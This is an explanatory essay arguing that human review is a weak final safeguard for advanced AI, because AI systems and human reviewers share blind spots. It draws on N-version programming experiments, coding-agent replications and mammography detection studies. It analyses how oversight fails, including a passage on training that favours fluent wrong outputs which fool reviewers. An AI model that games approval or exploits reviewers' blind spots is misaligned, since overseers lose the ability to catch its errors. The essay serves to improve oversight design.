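# Shared blind spots and the argument against human review as the final safeguard for advanced AI

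## The argument and the safeguard it is aimed at

Human review of AI output means that a person approves, corrects or rejects what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist signs a report that a program drafted, a police analyst reads an AI summary of a case file before it reaches a supervisor, or a programmer clicks "allow" before a coding agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) deletes files. Governments rely heavily on human review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents that prescribe it. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

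Often nothing stands behind the reviewer. Whatever the reviewer misses takes effect, and that makes the review a final safeguard.

The best-known legal version is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or policing. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. Providers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by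 their faces or other bodily traits, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These requirements cover what overseers must be able to do, but not how many errors they must catch, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) found no clear standard for when oversight counts as effective. No provider has to comply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in an annex to the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published one of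 these standards, on quality management.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people across many fields regard human oversight as a "critical—and perhaps final—safeguard". They recognize that oversight is difficult. In their framework, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, and the argument against human review starts from that dependence.

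### The argument in steps

1. In many deployments, a person's review is the last check before an AI output takes effect.
2. A last check protects people only to the extent that it stops the outputs that are wrong.
3. AI systems and their reviewers have shared blind spots, kinds of case on which both tend to be wrong, and a large part of the AI's errors falls there.
4. The errors that do the most harm are at least as hard to see as the rest.
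5. More care, more time or a second reviewer of the same kind does not remove a shared blind spot.

The argument's conclusion is that human review should not be the final safeguard for advanced AI, because it lets through a large share of the errors that matter most.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Most of the dispute is about how much of the AI's error falls in shared blind spots, and whether more diverse reviewers, better tools or smaller questions could shrink them.

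### Three claims about shared errors, and two other failures

Three claims hide behind the phrase "errors that people cannot see either", and they need different evidence.

One claim is that cases that are hard for the AI are mostly hard for people too, where difficulty means the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer, or a randomly chosen AI system of a given kind, fails on a case. For example, both can misread a blurred scan without either having influenced the other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a reason to expect this in medicine, which is that a language model that learned largely from human writing may have absorbed the same mental shortcuts that mislead doctors. It also gives reasons to doubt the claim, since doctors make mistakes when they are exhausted, while models change their answers when the same clinical facts are reordered. These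 weaknesses need not cause errors on the same patients, so the overlap has to be measured for each task.

The claim that the most harmful errors are the least visible is separate and less well supported. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential failures are quiet and plausible, and that they weaken the people and institutions that would have corrected them. Its best reason is a selection effect: organisations rarely adopt an obviously broken system at scale, so the failures that survive into daily use are the ones that look like normal operation. But it is a perspective piece with no estimate of how common such failures are, and there are counterexamples. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists two in which people caused enormous damage without concealing anything.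 In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Ordinary controls let both changes through, and everybody could see the results almost at once. The argument against relying on human review as the final safeguard still holds if the most harmful errors are not the least visible, because it needs only the weaker premise that harmful errors are no easier to spot than harmless ones.

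The last of the three is selection against the reviewer, in which a process such as training or search favours wrong outputs that look right to reviewers. The case itself may be easy, but the error is hard to see because the process discarded the versions a reviewer would have caught. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could happen when developers train on user approval, because tired overseers approve whatever reads fluently and the system learns to be fluent. A panel of reviewers who find different things difficult should help against shared difficulty, but it helps against selection only until the process begins to select for outputs that fool the panel.

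Deference, which psychologists also call automation bias, occurs when a reviewer accepts an AI output that the same reviewer would have judged wrong unaided. Randomised trials with physicians have measured it. Inattention occurs when the reviewer does not look properly. Both let errors through, and from outside both can look exactly like a shared blind spot. A table in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) separates them by recording the person's unaided judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision for each case. If the person was right but the AI and the final decision were wrong, the AI's advice led the person to give up a correct answer. If all three were wrong, the person had no correct answer to give up. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws a similar distinction in economic terms, between how much the AI's information duplicates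 the human's and how badly the human uses the AI's information.

A workplace that records only final decisions cannot tell these failures apart, even though they need different remedies. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to write down their own judgement before they see the model's, which is a sensible way to guard against deference. Breaks and lighter workloads help with inattention. Neither approach helps when a reviewer is rested and judges independently but is still wrong.

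### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose that a reviewer is right 83% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that the reviewer will stop 83% of the AI's errors, but this follows only if the two fail independently. A joint failure is a case on which both are wrong, and its probability is:

**probability of joint failure = (AI failure rate × reviewer failure rate) + covariance of failure**

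To derive the formula, let A equal 1 when the AI is wrong on a case and 0 otherwise, and let R equal 1 when the reviewer would let an error on that case through and 0 otherwise. The product A × R equals 1 only when both fail, so its average is the rate of joint failure. Covariance is defined as the average of the product minus the product of the averages. Rearranging this definition gives the formula, which therefore holds for any pair of AI and reviewer. Multiplying the two averages gives the correct rate of joint failure when the covariance is zero, but underestimates it when the covariance is positive. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses the same covariance for neural networks that work in parallel in a self-driving car.

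Optimists tend to estimate how often two reviewers will both miss a hazard by multiplying their individual miss rates, which assumes that their errors are independent. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, defends imperfect AI as an extra layer of safety in laboratories, and calculates that a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 60% will together miss only 8% (0.2 × 0.4). The same two accuracy figures are compatible with any joint failure rate from 0 to 20%. At 20%, the AI misses everything that the person misses and adds nothing. Radpour does say that the benefit depends on weakly correlated errors, and argues that software does not share human lapses such as fatigue. That is a fair point about lapses, but it leaves out hazards that even an alert chemist would not recognise.

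An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Of 1,000 cases, 900 are easy and 100 are hard.

| Cases | Number | AI error rate | AI errors | Reviewer's miss rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 1% | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 100 | 30% | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.9% | 39 | 17% | 24.9 |

The reviewer's 17% failure rate is an average over all 1,000 cases. At that rate, about 6.6 of the AI's 39 errors would get through, but 24.9 actually do, nearly four times as many. The relevant measure is the miss rate on AI errors, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through, which is 24.9 out of 39, or 64%. The covariance between the two parties' failures is about 0.018, which is large relative to the product of their failure rates, 0.0066. Neither party influenced the other, and they fail independently within each group of cases, so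 the covariance comes entirely from difficulty varying between cases. Software engineers worked out this result decades ago for independently written programs.

Changing the numbers a little shows how misleading the average miss rate can be. If the reviewer is trained to catch every error on easy cases, the average miss rate drops from 17% to 8%, but the number of errors that get through drops only from 24.9 to 24. If instead the AI improves so that it never errs on easy cases, it makes 30 errors rather than 39, and the reviewer's miss rate on AI errors rises from 64% to 80%. The argument singles out advanced AI because, as systems stop making the mistakes anyone would notice, the mistakes that remain are increasingly the ones reviewers miss. The total number of missed errors does not rise, and even in the original example the reviewer stops 14 errors, but there is a danger that people will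 rely on the average miss rate and believe the reviewer stops 32.

Real data show the same pattern. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items from tasks such as checking facts or deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human verdict. Unaided, the raters were right on 62.5% of all items, but on only 36.7% of those that the AI model Sonnet got wrong. Both were wrong on 22% of all items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7%. Their accuracy on the items Sonnet had got wrong fell to 20.6%, but the overall figure barely reflected this because accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet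 had got right. Shi and colleagues do not treat this comparison as proof of cause and effect.

Measuring how often clinicians and a model err on the same cases requires a large sample. In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases by Amoei and colleagues, clinicians err on 9.5%, a model errs on 7.5%, and both err on 1.5%, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. A model passes the proposed rule only if the audit shows that joint errors are below 1.2 times the independent rate. Joint errors are so rare that even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a comparison for its own clinicians, its own cases and a language model.

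Mitchell and colleagues suggest an easier method: plant known errors in AI output and count how many the overseer catches. This is a good way to test whether the overseer is paying attention, but not to test for shared blind spots, because whoever plants an error has to know that it is one.

### Solving a case and reviewing an answer

These measurements count people's failures to solve a case unaided, which differ from failures to spot an error in a finished answer. Shi's unaided raters never saw the AI's answer, and the clinicians in the proposed audit would record their diagnosis before seeing the model's. A person who cannot solve a problem may still see that a proposed solution is wrong, because a cited document does not exist or a sum does not add up. People also sometimes accept a fluent wrong answer to a case they would have got right alone. So the rate at which people and AI fail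 separately on the same cases is evidence about the miss rate, but it could overestimate or underestimate it.

Green thinks that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That seems right for predictions such as a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, where the score comes without reasons and the outcome is known only years later, if ever. But checking a completed crossword is plainly easier than solving it.

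Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, use the police as their case and argue that a force can't both fully check a language model's work and keep the time it saves. With older, narrow AI, the human and the machine did different jobs. The tool reported a probable face match, and the officer weighed it against everything else known about the suspect. A language model that summarises a case file does the analyst's own job. To find an error in the summary, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. A reviewer who already knows it doesn't need the summary, and any other reviewer must repeat the work the system was supposed to save.

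The same dilemma appears in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders, which notes that an AI system searching police video may miss decisive evidence, and that checking for this would mean watching the hours of footage. Claims that something is present are often quick to verify, but omissions rarely are. If the system reports a second officer at minute 42, a lawyer can check that in seconds, but if it reports nothing of interest, the lawyer has to watch the whole recording to be sure. An organisation can also check a sample of outputs in full and accept some uncertainty about the rest, so the dilemma is most serious where every output has to be right.

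The dilemma is also about the time and effort that review takes, and in one respect it overestimates human review, because it assumes that an analyst who redoes the work will get it right. An analyst who shares the AI's blind spot will redo the work and make the same mistake.

### Other critics of human oversight

Green reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues first that people cannot do what the 41 policies expect: they follow bad algorithmic advice, override good advice, and do little better when given explanations. He then argues that if oversight does not work, requiring it gives officials false comfort about flawed tools and shifts the blame from the agency heads and vendors who chose the tool to the frontline staff who use it. He would require agencies to justify in writing, with evidence, both the algorithm and the proposed oversight, and to win public approval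 before adopting either. Most of his evidence, however, concerns people deferring to algorithms or wrongly overriding them. It shows that review often fails, but not that it fails because humans and machines share blind spots, and Green leaves open how much a better design could improve review.

Two critiques from 2026 extend the argument to AI agents. They are not fully independent, since Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society is an author of both. Mitchell and colleagues build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge about the "ironies of automation", which argues that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are out of practice in the rare emergencies that most need a skilled human. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". To the objection that better explanations and logs will fix this, they reply that such tools are necessary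 but depend on the same capacities that heavy AI use wears down.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention, and that companies tend to supply only the means of intervening. A pause button does not help a user who cannot tell when to press it. They add that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent.

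Most of the remedies in these two works, such as breaks, rotation, retraining and better displays, depend on the reviewer being able to catch the error under better conditions. They would make little sense if shared blind spots were the main problem. If the blind-spot argument is right, some errors will get through even under the best conditions anyone can arrange.

### What review is for besides catching errors

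Defenders of human review first reply that catching errors was never its only purpose, which concedes much of the argument. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main aim but also mentions others, including accountability, human autonomy, ethical judgement and attention to unusual individual cases. Review can also give people a way to appeal, and it keeps somebody in a position to switch the system off. When reviewers fail to detect errors, some of these purposes are undermined more than others.

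Of the things human review is meant to provide, shared blind spots weaken responsibility the most. An organisation can always write a name on a form, and the law may hold that person liable, but this does not make them morally responsible. According to Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility requires causal power, self-control and sufficient knowledge of the situation, and a reviewer who could not have seen the error lacked that knowledge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise does not treat a named manager as responsible if they neither understand the system nor can change it. Passi and Singh use the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for a failure they could not prevent.

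Appeals hold up better because they bring in someone new. A woman who has been refused a benefit knows things about her own income that neither the software nor the caseworker knew. Green objects that appeals come after the harm, take time, and put the burden on people who may not know they can appeal. Appeals also do nothing about errors that the victim cannot see.

The argument against human review applies only partly to value judgements. Whether a family's circumstances justify an exception to a rule is a judgement, not a fact the reviewer might overlook, and there are good reasons to want a person to make it. But the person decides from a description, and if an AI system wrote it, the person will be relying on any mistakes in it. Green also cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to risk once an algorithm had put a number on it.

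The power to stop a system helps only against harm that shows itself early and grows with time. Knight Capital's losses mounted over 45 minutes, and stopping its system sooner would have saved millions of dollars a minute. For an irreversible act, or an error whose effects stay hidden, a stop button adds nothing beyond what detection already provides. Anyone who defends human review by pointing to the power to stop a system or hear an appeal is also relying on a check that comes after the reviewer's approval, so that approval is not the final safeguard.

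## Independently written programs that failed together

A second reviewer who works separately can serve as a check on the first. Two people who have never discussed a case should make different mistakes, so each should catch much of what the other misses. Software engineers tried this idea decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification, a computer runs all of them on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used another pair for signals and points around Gothenburg.

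The promised gains were large. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

### The 1986 experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar reflections, check them against fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests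 would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was right on 99.0%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

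Some joint failures would happen by chance, so Knight and Leveson worked out how many to expect. If failures are independent, multiplying the 27 success rates gives the probability that no program fails on a given input. A similar calculation gives the probability that exactly one fails, and whatever remains is the probability P that two or more fail. By the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, a 2026 blog post, that comes to about 127 of the million inputs. The test statistic measures how far the observed number K lies from the expected number, in standard deviations:

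**z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))**

Here n is the number of inputs. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and the actual value was 100.5.

One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 as well. Each program failed so rarely that less than one joint failure would be expected if their failures were independent. A shared teacher cannot explain the overlap, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had identified involved programs from both universities.

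They found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. In their examples, the faults that coincided were misunderstandings, while the others were slips, such as the wrong letter in an array index. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round, so two slightly different angles can have the same computed cosine. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered only one of the two angles (zero and 180 degrees) that would show it. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of those inputs. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that other programs shared.

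Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. The first is that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, and the students did give surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had troubled them most. The second is that programmers may make many individual slips, but compilers and tests catch those and leave the common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, ordinary quality control raises the proportion of remaining errors that are shared, just as a better AI system leaves its reviewer with errors that are harder to catch.

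### Why working separately is not enough

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a short proof that programs can fail together even if their programmers never influence one another.

1. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a given specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x.
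2. Pick two of these programs at random. On any particular input x their failures are independent, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)².
3. Nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so average over all of them. The probability that both programs fail is the average of θ², written E[θ²].
4. By the definition of variance, **E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)**.

If failures were independent, the probability that two programs both fail on a random input would be (E[θ])², where θ is the input's difficulty. The probability exceeds this by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Even programs that rarely fail can fail together more often than independence predicts, because their failures may be concentrated on the same inputs.

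Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and each condition holds half the time. Overall each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails on 25% of tosses. They actually do so on 26%, which is half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36. The extra percentage point is the variance in the probability of tails across the two conditions. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails is evidence that the 0.6 condition holds, which makes tails more likely for the other.

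One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. The probability that a second program fails when the first has failed is the joint failure rate divided by the single failure rate, or E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ], where θ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which no program fails on the input that makes up 99% of use, while up to 70% fail on the rare inputs. A randomly chosen program fails only 0.58% of the time. Two fail together 0.37% of the time, so when one has failed, the other fails in about 64% of cases. A reviewer's miss rate on AI errors is the same kind of quantity, and it can be high even when both the AI and the reviewer look nearly perfect.

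Adding more programs reduces failures less than independence predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000 and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A vote among five programs then reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas independence predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, rather than the five that independence predicts. On an input that causes 60% of programs to fail, the majority is usually wrong, and adding programs makes it wrong more often. A panel of reviewers who vote would have the same problem with any case that most of them misjudge. Letting a single objection stop the output avoids this but causes more false alarms.

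The theorem is about averages over all possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee point out, but someone who picks two programs at random cannot count on getting such a pair.

Writing a program differs from checking one. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) partly connects the two by applying the proof to the search for faults in a finished program. Difficulty is now the probability that a given method of checking misses a given fault. The algebra is the same, so using one method twice never does better than independence predicts, and does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others.

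### Reviewers who find different cases hard

There is a way out, which Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, found by dropping the assumption that both programs come from the same population. Suppose that two teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. Each input now has two difficulties, θ_A for programs written by method A and θ_B for those written by method B, and:

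**probability that both fail = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)**

This is the covariance formula for an AI and its reviewer, applied to difficulties. If each input is equally hard for both methods, the covariance is the variance of difficulty, which cannot be negative. With different methods, the covariance can be zero. It can also be negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and then the pair does better than it would if the two failed independently.

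The invented example of 1,000 cases, where the AI makes 9 errors on easy cases and 30 on hard ones, shows how much this matters for review. Suppose a second person also checks every case separately, and either reviewer can stop the output by objecting.

| Second reviewer | Miss rate, easy cases | Miss rate, hard cases | Average miss rate | AI errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 24.9 |
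| Same as the first | 10% | 80% | 17% | 19.3 |
| Equally good on everything | 30% | 30% | 30% | 7.5 |
| Good at what the first finds hard | 50% | 10% | 46% | 2.9 |

Multiplying the average miss rates predicts that two reviewers of the first kind will let through only about 1.1 errors (39 × 0.17 × 0.17), but 19.3 get past them, almost all on hard cases. Reaching the predicted figure would take fifteen such reviewers, assuming each has a separate 20% chance of catching each hard error. Any error that no reviewer of this kind can see will get through however many are added.

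The reviewer who misses 30% of errors everywhere has a higher average miss rate than the first, so an employer comparing averages would reject this person. Yet adding this reviewer cuts the errors that get through to 7.5. Even alone, this reviewer would let through only 11.7, fewer than the two similar reviewers let through together. The last reviewer in the table is the best partner of all, despite being wrong almost half the time.

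So the reply that diverse reviewers can repair human review is sound in principle. But reviewers with different employers, degrees or nationalities help only if they find different cases difficult, and finding that out requires a record of which cases each person gets wrong. Littlewood and his co-authors on fault detection concede that negative covariance may be unlikely between programs. They think it more plausible between methods of checking, because running tests and reading code can be good at finding different faults. That is a reason to give a second reviewer a different procedure rather than simply have the two reviewers work separately.

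### The critics, and the case for redundancy anyway

The 1986 result angered some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990. The critics blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They also considered the task too small to allow much diversity, complained that the 1986 paper did not document how the programmers were kept apart, and pointed to a six-program experiment at UCLA in which identical faults were rare.

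Knight and Leveson have good answers to most of these criticisms. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a much lower rate than any published for the UCLA experiments. The students had tested their own work before the 200 acceptance tests, and some of them lived 3,000 miles apart. The UCLA specification was longer, at 64 pages, partly because it prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity. Counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Many of the faults in the 1986 programs looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. The most persuasive answer is a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected independence. Its methods closely resembled UCLA's, and its team included one of the critics.

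Mark Joseph, another critic, objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when most of its programs make the same error, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every case in which most programs failed, whether or not the errors matched. They replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Even if Joseph's objection holds for aircraft, it offers little reassurance about human review. A reviewer who misses an error approves the output, so two reviewers who both miss it will agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

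All the university experiments used students, so it is unclear whether professionals would share more faults or fewer. Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers also all worked from the same specification. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults came from ambiguity in it, but according to Shape of Code, there is no known published study of how much a shared specification contributes. Human reviewers usually share a manual too, so this uncertainty does not make the result less relevant to them.

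In 1997 the software engineer Les Hatton argued that redundancy is worthwhile even when programs don't fail independently, because three ordinary programs and a vote can be more reliable than one very good program that costs as much as all three. Knight and Leveson never claimed that redundancy was useless, and their 1986 data support Hatton's argument. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculate that the average program in that experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average three-program system on 0.004%, a nineteenfold improvement. But in four of the six test conditions of the NASA experiment, the improvement was only two- to fivefold. Hatton expected the advantage to grow as programs got better. It generally did in the 1986 data when Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs, but in the NASA data it tended to be smallest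 where the programs were most reliable. They accept that neither experiment was designed to settle this question.

Hatton's point is a fair correction to any blind-spot argument that treats a second similar reviewer as worthless. It is less reassuring about a final safeguard, where the number of errors that still get through matters more than the average improvement. Averages are also a poor guide to a particular system, since some of the three-program systems from 1986 were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

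### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming was expensive because writing three programs cost roughly three times as much as writing one. AI has removed most of that cost. In 2026, two groups tested whether AI-written programs fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reran the 1986 experiment with its original specification. They combined five coding-agent products, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. The 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests were then run on a million random inputs. More than half never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

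Mixing agents helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents. The groups of programs with identical failures also included different programming languages. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, and one of its passages about angles is ambiguous. However, the most common mistake looks more like a misunderstanding of geometry. Two launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle.

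Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they call strong evidence that the method is useful. These averages overstate the benefit, because one very bad program accounted for 56% of single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting was good at overruling that program but poor at removing the shared mistake. The groups that still failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs, close to the maximum of 419.

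Mixing helped more in a broader test. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did.

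A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a vote among three did so 90% of the time, and a vote among five 91%. To separate the effect of diversity from the quality of the programs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated the improvement each vote would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and what share of it the vote actually achieved. Groups of three from a single model achieved 27%, and groups that mixed models achieved 44%. The pair of models with the least similar failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59%. Changing the programming language helped less, and asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Stronger models also tended to have more distinctive failures. This is mildly encouraging for advanced AI, although the study left out the largest models, partly because of their cost. Even so, the most reliable pair of models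 solved 97% of problems by voting, while the best model alone solved 98%.

Nogueira and colleagues then read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, which asked how values on a grid were connected, most of the 34 programs that failed made the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. The 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, which made their errors look more varied than they were.

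## Radiologists and AI reading the same images

Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they had a reference program to compare answers with. Radiologists seldom have a comparable reference, but breast screening comes close. A biopsy determines whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and a cancer that the readers missed is usually found later, either at the next screening or when a doctor diagnoses it before then (an "interval cancer"). Researchers can then check how people and software assessed the original mammograms.

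### The reader and the machine as one system

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) analyses mammography using the mathematics that Eckhardt and Lee developed for independently written programs. A detection aid marks spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to examine. The radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The model covers only women who have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer.

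They first considered treating the two as parallel detectors, so that detection fails only when both overlook the cancer. That model needs the machine's marks to have no effect on how the radiologist reads the rest of the image, and they saw no way to guarantee this. Their second model allows for any such effect:

**system failure = h + m × (k − h)**

Here m is the probability that the machine fails to mark the cancer, h is the probability that the reader misses a cancer the machine has marked, and k is the probability that the reader misses one it has not marked. All three vary with the kind of case. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures of a realistic size:

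| Cancers | Share | Machine fails (m) | Reader fails, cancer marked (h) | Reader fails, cancer unmarked (k) | System fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.143 |
| Difficult | 10% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.605 |
| All | 100% | 0.104 | – | – | 0.189 |

Suppose engineers could make the machine ten times more reliable, but on only one kind of case. Improving it on difficult cases would lower the system's failure rate from 0.189 to 0.171. Improving it on easy cases would lower the rate only to 0.187, about an eighth of the gain, even though easy cases account for 60% of the machine's failures.

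The reason is the difference between k and h. On easy cancers, the reader misses 18% without a mark (k) and 14% with one (h), so a mark prevents 4 misses per 100 cancers. On difficult cancers, it prevents 50 per 100. The gain from improving the machine on one type of case is that type's share of all cases, times the drop in the machine's failure rate, times k − h. The gain is 0.9 × 0.063 × 0.04 = 0.002 for easy cases and 0.1 × 0.369 × 0.5 = 0.018 for difficult ones. Even a perfect machine would leave the overall failure rate at 0.166, because readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that the machine has correctly marked.

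Here too, when the AI improves on easy cases, its remaining errors are harder for the reader to catch, and the share the reader misses rises from 46% to 80%.

Strigini and colleagues warn that a large k − h need not mean that the machine's marks help readers. The "difficult" group might mix fairly hard cancers, which the reader and the machine both usually find, with very hard ones, which both usually miss. In that case the machine's success would merely correlate with the reader's, and improving the machine would achieve less than the model predicts. To find out whether the marks help, someone has to observe readers working on the same images with and without the machine.

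### Readers who trusted a clean image

An earlier British trial compared 50 professionals reading with and without a detection aid and found no significant difference on average, but it included too few cancers that the aid had missed to show how readers cope with machine errors. So for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the aid had failed to mark. Twenty readers saw the cases with the aid's output. They did so poorly that the team recruited 19 other readers to judge the same films without the aid.

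| Cancers | Number | Readers with the aid recalled | Readers without it recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Aid marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Aid marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% |

Readers without the aid missed 10% of the cancers it had marked and 43% of those it had not. The aid could not have influenced these readers, so the gap shows that they and the aid had difficulty with many of the same cancers. Readers with the aid missed 61% of the unmarked cancers. Roughly two thirds of those misses would therefore have happened without the aid, and the rest look like deference to it.

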